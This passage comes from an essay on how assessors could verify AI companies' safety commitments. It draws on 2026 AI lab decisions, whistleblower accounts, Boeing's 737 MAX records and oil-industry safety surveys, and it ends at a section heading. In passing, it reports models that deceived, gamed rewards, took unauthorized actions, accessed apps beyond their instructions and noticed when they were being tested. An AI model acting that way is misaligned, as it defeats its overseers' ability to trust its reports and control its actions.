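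OpenAI also had other reasons to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but argued that even more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, the staff may have enforced the commitment more effectively than the document did. Investors were another audience for the pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as appearing to compete to be more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down enough to lose customers.

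Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Publicity is a weak explanation for the decision, because OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

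Poor product quality is a much better explanation. The model was supposed to be especially good at working without human help, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) lists faults that would matter a great deal to anyone who gave it access to their accounts. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might still have withheld it, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a new model to sell.

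An assessor could better judge whether safety rules led to the decision by finding out whether OpenAI wrote down its standard for deception before it saw the results, whether it had sold earlier models with similar results, and whether staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra went through an alignment evaluation that could block a model before internal use. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation but failed the one for release, OpenAI may have been applying a lower standard to internal use. If the model failed both and OpenAI stopped using it, customers' complaints would not explain the decision.

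Before the summer's incidents, and without much publicity, Anthropic made several decisions that delayed its own work. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before they returned to their old jobs. This is better than a fixed period, which a team could wait out without making progress.

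In the same month, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls it the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 to be delayed over fears that it would disrupt society. Anthropic gave up sales to the public and donated $100 million in credits for organisations to check their own systems. The decision also made the model famous, and the company could still use it internally.

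The training pauses that followed the July incidents are harder to explain as publicity. On August 14, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) later reported that the company had disclosed suspending higher-risk training tasks for several weeks after those incidents. A company seeking credit would probably not have kept quiet for a month. But Anthropic disclosed the pauses two weeks after OpenAI had received attention for its own, so reputation may explain the announcement better than the decision to pause. An outside assessor in mid-August would not have known about Anthropic's pauses and might have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

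Much of this work would also have improved Anthropic's products. Broken training tasks waste computing power, and weak security exposes the company's most valuable property to theft. The discarded days of training are stronger evidence than the repairs that the commitment affected decisions, since a model that games its rewards can look better on some measures than it is. But a company that cared only about quality might also have discarded that training.

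The largest delay came in November, when Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next major model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Dario Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

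Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it can't have been a way to raise the offer price. But he announced it in an essay asking for laws that would block the training of insufficiently protected models, and such laws are easier to ask for after delaying his own company's model. Anthropic kept selling its current products. Large engineering projects often slip by six weeks anyway, so an assessor should check whether the chips, data and staff for the training run were ready in November. If they weren't, the safety delay may not have held up the run.

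Staff at both companies doubt that such restraint will last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the pretraining delay.

That reply is partly fair, since the delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give something up for safety. But Amodei presented the delay as a choice, not as something the company's policy required. Different leaders, or the same ones with a competitor closer behind, could choose otherwise. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, objected similarly to the summer's pauses, telling Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

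January will provide a better test. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic could write down now what would satisfy it, and let an outsider keep a dated copy. If it fell short in January, we could then see whether it followed its rule and made the costly decision to wait, or started anyway.

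### Boeing's records

AI companies have not opened their internal records to this kind of inspection. Boeing had to open many of its own after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

In January 2020, Boeing released more than 100 pages of employees' messages that it had given to Congress and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. One employee wrote that the 737 MAX was "designed by clowns". Another asked a colleague whether he would put his family on a MAX flown by pilots trained in its simulators, and said that he wouldn't. Boeing called the messages completely unacceptable and said they did not reflect the company.

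The messages show that some employees had lost confidence while Boeing was describing the plane as safe. They are less useful for judging the plane itself, because many were about faulty flight simulators and people exaggerate when they complain to friends. A more restrained email from 2017 is more damaging. In it, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote that regulators must not require simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737, and that "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

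The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, explains why Boeing had so much to lose if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if they did. Anyone at Boeing who concluded that pilots needed the training would have been recommending something that would cost the company a lot of money.

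The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2017 the company learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It decided to fix the alert in a software update planned for 2020 and kept delivering planes in the meantime. Boeing maintained that the missing alert did not make the plane unsafe.

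All of these records existed before the first crash. An assessor who had seen the contract would have known which finding Boeing most needed to avoid, and could have asked for every test of how pilots responded to MCAS. The 2012 result should have led to a redesign or a written reason for not redesigning. Boeing also had a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An AI company may have similar contracts, such as one promising a large customer a new model by a certain date, and an assessor should ask for those along with the test results.

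The law Congress passed in response to the crashes required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had 24 members from government, airlines, manufacturers, unions and universities. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and visited six Boeing sites. Their report, which the FAA published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

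The panel observed a "disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other members of the organization" on safety culture. Many employees could not explain the company's safety culture program, and interviewees questioned whether they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that checks designs for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against its members, but the panel found that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions. Boeing said it would review the findings and learn from them.

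The review was thorough, as these numbers show, but it wasn't designed to answer the assessor's question. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, and we can't infer how common a view was from 250 interviews at a company with well over 100,000 employees. The panel established that managers and staff understood the company's safety efforts differently. To learn whether those efforts had changed any decision, the assessor would have to look at deliveries Boeing delayed, defects it put off fixing and production targets it missed in order to fix defects.

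About seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but the company could not find one.

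## Weighing the accounts of whistleblowers and departing staff

When a company kept no record of a decision, or won't show the record to outsiders, an assessor has to ask the people who were there. Since 2024, a number of insiders have spoken publicly about AI companies, most of them while leaving. Journalists tend to call everything these insiders say a "safety concern", although some describe events they witnessed and others predict a global catastrophe.

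### Grading each claim

An assessor should grade each claim rather than the person making it, because one resignation letter can contain both an eyewitness report and a guess. Suppose the biologist at the company that made the pathogen promise resigns and says publicly that she was in the room on March 3 when managers set the launch date, a week before the outside testers started work; that the company no longer cares about safety; and that its model will help someone start an epidemic within two years.

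Calendars could confirm the date of the meeting. Her claim that the company no longer cares is an interpretation of other people's motives, and she may know little more about the epidemic than any other biologist. If the calendars match her account, we should trust her more as a witness, but the forecast is hardly any more likely to come true.

| What to ask about a claim | Reason to give it more weight | Reason to give it less |
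|---|---|---|
| What could she see first-hand? | She attended the meeting or ran the test | A colleague told her about it |
| Could anyone check it? | It includes a date, a number or a document that could prove her wrong | It describes a mood or a trend |
| What does she gain or lose by making it? | It could cost her money, friends or a job | It helps her new employer or her lawsuit |
| Who or what confirms it? | Documents, or colleagues who saw the same thing separately | Only people who heard it from her |

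The assessor also has to decide whether the insider doubts that the company will keep its promise, that keeping it would make anyone safer, or that the danger is real, because a well-supported claim about one of these can be irrelevant to the question being assessed.

Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because strength in one row can't always make up for weakness in another. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, he put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, which was 85 percent of his family's net worth. That is excellent evidence that he meant what he said, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about how soon AI would surpass people.

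Money also makes some readers suspicious of critics. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 about David Robinson's resignation, quotes online commenters who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help, but it might not show what the commenters expect, because a former employee who still owns shares would lose money if the criticism lowered their price. Wealth explains the timing of criticism better than the criticism itself, because someone who can now afford to speak may have held the same view for years. An old email raising the problem would show that they had.

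### A complaint about resources

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He accused the company of putting new products ahead of its safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that he had for some time disagreed with its leaders about priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

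The complaint about computing power deserves the highest grade. Leike ran the team that needed it, and OpenAI would have records of what the team requested and received. Kahn's half a dozen sources later described managers refusing those requests. Some of these sources may have worked for Leike, so they are better witnesses to the refusals than to the managers' reasons. Leike's broader charge about safety culture is harder to grade because he saw his own research much more closely than other teams' launch preparations.

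Leike described a shortage but did not say that OpenAI had broken its 20 percent pledge. Other people compared the shortage with the pledge. An assessor who attributes the stronger accusation to Leike would count one source too many for it.

Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that the company was committed to doing it. The reply was gracious but conceded almost nothing, because Altman didn't say whether managers had turned the team down, or why. Leike may have had something to gain from his public criticism, since he joined Anthropic, a competitor, less than two weeks later. But people who could have contradicted him about the computing power supported him.

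### Charges about values and culture

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) calls the letter lofty. Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, interprets this to mean that the company's values give way under commercial pressure.

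He may have meant that, but he wrote something milder. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, as well as at Anthropic. Sharma was well placed to see how Anthropic made decisions about safeguards, but his letter names no incident that an assessor could check.

Sharma's account included nothing specific for Anthropic to answer. About two weeks later, the company withdrew its commitment to pause, partly because of competition. Sharma named no decision, so we can't tell whether he had this one in mind. The obvious step is to ask him which values people set aside, when, and at whose request. His answers would then need to be graded as separate claims.

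David Robinson's account is more detailed. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), a Taiwanese report on his essay in The Atlantic, says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. The headline calls him an engineer, but Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team learned from the models' builders what the models could do and what might go wrong, then explained it to the public.

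That job makes him a strong witness on how much time staff had to prepare a launch and how test results became a published report, but he is a weaker one on whether engineers will learn to control future models. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo piece, was inclined to trust him because he seemed to have joined OpenAI sceptical of both the industry's enthusiasts and its doomsayers, then changed his mind about the catastrophic risks. Marshall also wondered whether anyone can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions.

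Robinson mainly criticized the company's pace. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). According to Newtalk's summary, he said mistakes like those of the summer were not unusual, given how fast and flexibly people there worked. He added that the industry could not yet define alignment, meaning how to train AI to respect human values, and that models were getting better at noticing when they were being tested.

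Most of these charges, as Newtalk and Constantin report them, are doubts that keeping the promises in OpenAI's framework would be enough. If models behave differently when tested, for example, a company could run every required test on time and still learn too little. None of the reported charges is that OpenAI released a model its framework barred.

News summaries differ on what remedy he proposes. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he insists new rules and laws are not enough, while Marshall took him to be arguing mainly for government regulation. He could hold both views, but anyone who cites him on this should quote the essay itself.

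He wrote the framework, so he may prefer to believe that the rules were sound and the culture failed. But he also concedes that his own work did not make the company careful enough, which people are usually reluctant to admit.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Even if all of this is true, it does not necessarily answer a complaint about pace.

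An assessor could use the records of those 12 launches to check Robinson's charge. For each launch, the assessor would ask Robinson and OpenAI when managers set the date, when the last test results came in, and whether anyone on his team asked for more time. If the team asked for a delay five times and got it four times, "sprints" is an exaggeration, but if it never got one, his charge becomes much more serious. Either result would be more useful than his remark on NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

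### Claims that nobody has solved the problem

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan. He thought people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake for civilization, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

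His comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is valuable because few critics have worked at both. But his impression of OpenAI is older, and the company has grown quickly. His work on training also may not have shown him how executives approved a release. He may have given up unvested equity by leaving before Anthropic went public, which suggests he was sincere.

Coxon also estimated in The Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nobody will be able to check this forecast, even though it has a date, because "could" allows for any outcome and people would disagree about what being out of control means.

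Two of his colleagues still at Anthropic then supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

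Insiders are good witnesses to what their colleagues believe and to the state of the research. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan deserves particular weight, because he made it while his employer was preparing to sell shares. His remark about extinction was probably less risky for him, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about AI. Anthropic could use an anonymous poll to check Marks's claim about senior staff.

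None of this confirms that Anthropic acted irresponsibly or broke a promise. A company that continues without having solved alignment breaks its word only if it promised to stop until alignment was solved. Anthropic's old commitment to pause came closer to such a promise than anything in its current policy. An assessor should therefore treat Hubinger's admission as strong reason to doubt that following the policy will keep anyone safe, but as almost no evidence about whether Anthropic follows it.

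The probabilities are personal judgments too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The News International reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who once worked at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction from AI smarter than humans at about 50 percent. The questions differed, but the wide range suggests that access to a company's models is not enough to determine the risk.

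Nolan writes that executives at both companies have disputed that safety and capability necessarily conflict. They argue that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, though their lapses can do more harm, and they hope such models will help make later ones safe. Coxon objects that they are relying on this help before anyone knows whether it will work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a position partly in line with Coxon's that month, calling the race towards self-improving models risky and favouring both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

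### Anonymous accounts and the number of sources

Readers can't judge what an anonymous source could see or stands to gain, so they have to trust whoever did the interviews. Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department in 2024 after speaking with more than 200 people, including staff at the leading AI companies. One person described a lax approach to safety at a company that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain a highly capable system it expected to build soon.

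Because the report did not identify the companies, no assessor could investigate these charges and no company could rebut them. Gladstone also asked some insiders to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but that was the likely outcome even if the 20 percent estimate was right.

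Anonymous claims can still be specific. One of the 16 anonymous cases AIWI has collected is from April 2025, when insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They also said testers had sometimes worked on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. A test calendar and a list of model versions would show whether they were right. OpenAI told the Financial Times, which had published the claims, that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That is a defense of the shorter schedule, but it doesn't address which version the testers had. The claim about versions, though anonymous, is more useful to an assessor than anything in Sharma's signed letter.

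The November 2026 Axios report by Mills has the most sources. She cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for the claim that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be safely released. With that many sources, it is very unlikely that one person with a grudge misled the reporter, and it is hard to deny that the debates took place.

Accounts from 24 insiders can't show how common their view is. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them. If 3 percent think the newest models can't be released safely, that is 300 people, and a reporter with good contacts may well find 24 of them. If 60 percent think so, that is 6,000 people, and she might still stop at 24.

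Having many sources also helps less if they all learned of something in the same way. Suppose each source has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If three people witnessed an event separately, the chance that all three are wrong about it is 1 in 125, but if they all heard about it from the same colleague, the chance is still one in five. WIRED had published an account of OpenAI from anonymous sources in August, and if some of the same people later spoke to Mills, the two reports would support each other less than they seem to.

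Not every claim in Mills's article comes from all two dozen sources. She attributes the fear that executives will choose profits over safety to researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean, and the view that executives are out of touch to "multiple" employees. Her sources include people who work outside the companies. Some sources think the problems can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. By comparison, Kahn's sources all supported one claim about the Superalignment team's computing power.

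Mills's sources mostly allege that the danger is unsolved. Their account is compatible with a working commitment on release, because a company that keeps a dangerous model off the market may be doing what it promised. The fear about profits is a prediction that the companies may stop keeping their promises. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the companies decide to keep their best models for internal use, promises about release will matter less, and an assessor should ask these sources what staff are allowed to do with the models now.

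### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Public accounts come from an unrepresentative group of employees. Those who leave contented rarely publish essays about leaving, and newspapers would have little reason to report them. Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, and noted that their reasons varied. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with a safety framework.

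Gizmodo has compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band whose drummers keep dying. Its timeline includes Leike and Miles Brundage in 2024 and Andrea Vallone in 2025. This looks like high turnover, but we would need to compare it with turnover among product team leaders over the same period. Rivals also recruit people with these skills, and some people leave for better offers.

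People who leave also interpret one another's departures. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned but suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AI as capable as people and wasn't ready for it. Readers shouldn't count the others as critics based on his suspicion alone.

Fear keeps other critics from speaking publicly. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had searched for leakers using a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and email. Employees who heard about that might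 reasonably stop talking to reporters, even anonymously.

The public critics may be a few unhappy people on a contented staff, or they may be the only ones who could risk speaking while their colleagues stayed silent out of fear. An assessor could learn more by listing everyone who left a company's safety teams between two dates, including those who said nothing, and asking all of them about the same decisions. The assessor should also ask people who left product teams the same questions. Some in both groups would refuse to answer, but the assessor would know how many.

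### What earlier whistleblowers changed

AIWI has also documented six people who raised concerns under their own names at AI and other technology companies.

| Person and company | What they brought forward | Change that AIWI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine that Google was building for China | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Research on the risks of AI, which executives stopped her from publishing | Google set up a responsible AI unit |
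| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Internal documents showing that the company knew its products did harm | New laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety problems, which he reported to US regulators | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept selling the product |
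| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | An exit agreement that threatened critics' vested equity | Public scrutiny, and possibly laws protecting AI whistleblowers |

All six tried internal channels first, and AIWI says that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases don't show that whistleblowers usually succeed, because AIWI published 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed, including these six, and someone whose warning changed nothing is less likely to become well known. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

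Some of the changes might have happened anyway. The European Commission proposed its law in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of its own in May 2021. Haugen didn't testify until October 2021, though she may have strengthened both laws. American regulators had been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software since 2021, more than two years before the recall. AIWI is inconsistent about Kokotajlo, writing in one place that his case influenced several pieces of legislation and in another that the direct link is unknown.

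Still, unlike many of the recent resignation letters, each of the six drew attention to something specific, such as a project, a set of documents, a product or a contract, that other people could examine and the company could change. Kokotajlo is the clearest example because he made both kinds of claim. His warning that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building remained a matter of opinion, but reporters could obtain and print the exit agreement, and OpenAI dropped its terms within days.

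Three of the six whistleblowers founded organizations to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he or she criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but is still unemployed.

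## Surveying employees and reading the results

Whistleblowers can describe what they saw, but they can't say how many of their colleagues agree. To find out, an assessor has to ask everyone the same questions, including people who would never talk to a reporter. Two well-documented examples come from the oil industry, one from the year after a disaster and one from the weeks before.

### BP's refineries after Texas City

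On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to review all five of its US refineries. The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than falls and car crashes (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

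The BP panel gave a questionnaire to the whole refinery workforce as well as holding interviews, which Boeing's expert panel later relied on heavily. In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72 percent) answered it. For each of 65 statements, they said whether they agreed, tended to agree, tended to disagree, disagreed, or had no opinion. To protect them, the panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

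The table shows the percentage of respondents at three refineries who disagreed or tended to disagree with four of the statements. The first figure in each cell is for operators, who run the equipment, and the second is for operations managers.

| Statement, shortened | Toledo | Texas City | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management backs process safety with actions and not just slogans | 54 / 12 | 29 / 6 | 12 / 5 |
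| Operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners on process safety | 49 / 14 | 35 / 16 | 11 / 5 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety improvement | 45 / 19 | 30 / 6 | 15 / 3 |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 52 / 24 | 43 / 22 | 14 / 10 |

At Toledo, about one in eight managers thought the commitment was just slogans, compared with more than half of operators. An executive who asked only managers would have underestimated the doubt. In the panel's interviews there, senior managers typically said that production and cost savings did not override process safety, while hourly workers widely believed that production came first. Operators and managers at Cherry Point gave fairly similar answers, so the gap between ranks isn't always this large.

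Workers also distinguished between their direct supervisors and more senior managers. At Toledo, 25 percent of operators said they could not safely challenge their own supervisor's decisions, and about twice as many said the same of refinery management. A single question about "your managers" would have hidden this difference.

Toledo's workers gave the worst answers to the questionnaire, even though the explosion happened at Texas City. Managers at Texas City told the panel that production had once taken priority and that the culture was changing rapidly, so Texas City may have been worse before the accident. The panel could not check whether opinions had improved because nobody had given the questionnaire before.

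Workers can also be confident when the equipment is unsafe. At BP's Whiting refinery, only 16 percent of operators thought management's commitment was just slogans. But of the four refineries the panel's technical consultants reviewed, Whiting was the only one where they found a condition they considered an imminent hazard. Pressure had built up between several safety disks, which are meant to burst in an emergency, and the relief valves behind them. This can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the pressure in their quarterly logs for two years.

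Many operators thought short-term financial goals compromised process safety, but the panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. It did find that, before 2006, refinery managers' performance contracts rewarded low injury rates and gave no significant incentive for process safety. So the operators were right that BP paid managers to focus on things other than process safety, but this doesn't show that anyone knowingly traded safety for profit.

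BP already had a confidential hotline, Open Talk, but its US refineries received only two process safety reports through it in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. These low numbers were weak evidence that the refineries had few problems, because most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of the hotline, and others doubted that it was anonymous and would not use it.

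The panel published its questionnaire, so other companies could have used it and compared their results with BP's. *The impact of the BP baker report* describes a survey, conducted two years later, of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. They considered the panel's findings relevant to other plants but reported that few organizations had given the questionnaire to their own staff.

### The Deepwater Horizon crew

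Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, hired Lloyd's Register, a firm that assesses industrial risks, to survey its crews. Two inspectors visited the rig from March 12 to 16, 2010, and questioned at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews, according to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP's summary of reporting by The New York Times. Five weeks later the rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

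Energy Voice reports that about 54 percent of workers on the Deepwater Horizon said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, as did 43 percent across the four rigs inspectors visited. Nearly 40 percent on the four rigs said the company investigated past problems mainly to assign blame. *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010) quotes the Times as saying that workers "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig" and that some thought drilling had taken priority over planned maintenance.

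Transocean had some grounds for emphasizing that the survey had found the rig's overall safety management "relatively strong". Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the survey report's finding that "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns" and expected action if the problem was within the rig's immediate control. Workers may have trusted the people on board but feared the company ashore, much as Toledo's operators trusted their supervisors more than refinery management. A crew can repair a handrail itself but needs the company's approval to take the rig out of service for a month of repairs. The published figures don't separate supervisors from the workers under them, so we can't tell whether the two groups disagreed as they did at BP.

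If 40 people answered, 54 percent is about 22 of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the result could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low, so chance could explain why it was higher than the figure for the four rigs combined. Using focus groups may have made the figure too low, because anyone afraid of reprisals had to say so in front of colleagues.

An inspection the year before supports the complaint about blame. British safety inspectors had visited four Transocean rigs in the North Sea, and the trade magazine SHP reports that in their leaked findings they praised the company's training but described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". This doesn't mean fear caused the explosion, because crews on the other rigs in the Lloyd's Register survey were also afraid and those rigs did not explode.

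### Writing the questions

Safety culture surveys usually ask about an organization in general. Lamar University's *Sample Safety Culture Survey Report*, for example, covers topics such as respect at work, communication and whether people feel free to raise concerns without retaliation. An assessor who wants to know about a particular commitment has to ask about it specifically.

The company with the pathogen promise could give its staff these questions.

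| What the assessor wants to know | Question |
|---|---|
| Do staff doubt that the company will keep the promise? | If outside testers got past the safeguards the day before a launch, would the company postpone it? |
| Do they doubt that keeping it would make anyone safer? | If outside testers failed for two weeks, would you expect the safeguards to stop a skilled attacker for a year? |
| Do they doubt the danger? | Could our next model, without safeguards, substantially help a novice make a dangerous pathogen? |
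| What do they think their colleagues believe? | Out of every 100 employees here, how many would say the company would postpone the launch? |
| What have they seen? | In the past 12 months, did you see anyone ask to delay a launch for safety reasons? What happened? |
| How much could they have seen? | Did you take part in preparing or approving a launch in that time? |

Every question should offer "don't know" as an option, and the assessor should report how many people chose it. At Texas City, 32 percent of full-time health, safety, security and environmental staff thought operational pressures led to cutting corners, and another 32 percent did not know or had no opinion. A report that gave only the first figure could lead readers to think the other two-thirds were satisfied.

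The question about colleagues can reveal pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 60 percent of staff think the company would launch anyway, but the average doubter guesses that only 20 percent of colleagues agree. Most doubters wrongly believe they are in a small minority. If the average guess is instead 55 percent, doubters already know roughly how common their view is, and the assessor should look for another reason for their silence.

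Employees' mood has less effect on their answers when a survey asks about specific events. After a famous colleague resigns, staff may become gloomier about the company without having learned anything new about its launches. Someone who remembers a request to delay a launch can say roughly when it happened and what managers decided, and the assessor can look for it in the company's records. But thirty people may remember the same request, so the assessor has to count separate requests as well as the people who recall one.

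Results can also depend on whether agreeing with a statement is the favourable answer. At Cherry Point, only 5 percent of maintenance workers disagreed that management backed process safety with actions, but 41 percent agreed that process safety was secondary to production in their own work group. Perhaps they trusted management more than their own group. Or some may have agreed out of habit or misread the second statement, where agreeing was now the unfavourable answer. An assessor should first try the questionnaire on a few employees and ask them to explain their answers. She should also word some important questions both ways.

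### Results by team

A company-wide average can obscure what the best-informed employees think. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees doubt that it would postpone a launch, including 16 of the 20 people who test models before release. The testers' doubts deserve more attention than those of 16 people in sales, because the testers have seen what managers do with a bad test result.

Confidence can also vary with rank, but the assessor shouldn't assume that managers will always be more confident, as they were at BP. Samuel Marks said that more senior staff at Anthropic were more worried about AI, though he was describing worry about the danger itself, not about whether the company keeps its promises.

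The smaller the group, the easier it is to work out who said what. The BP panel set a minimum group size of 15, so it could not report how Toledo's maintenance managers had answered. The same rule at an AI company could hide the answers of the few people responsible for testing a particular danger.

A minimum group size also fails to protect people if readers can subtract one published result from another. Suppose a company reports that 12 of the 40 people in a department doubt the commitment, and that 4 of the 30 people in one of its teams do. Readers can then calculate that eight of the other ten people are doubters. The assessor should therefore decide which groups to report before seeing the answers, and check that no combination of results reveals the figure for a group below the minimum size. She can interview people in very small teams separately and use what they say to decide which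 records to request, without publishing a figure for the team.

### Using a die to protect respondents

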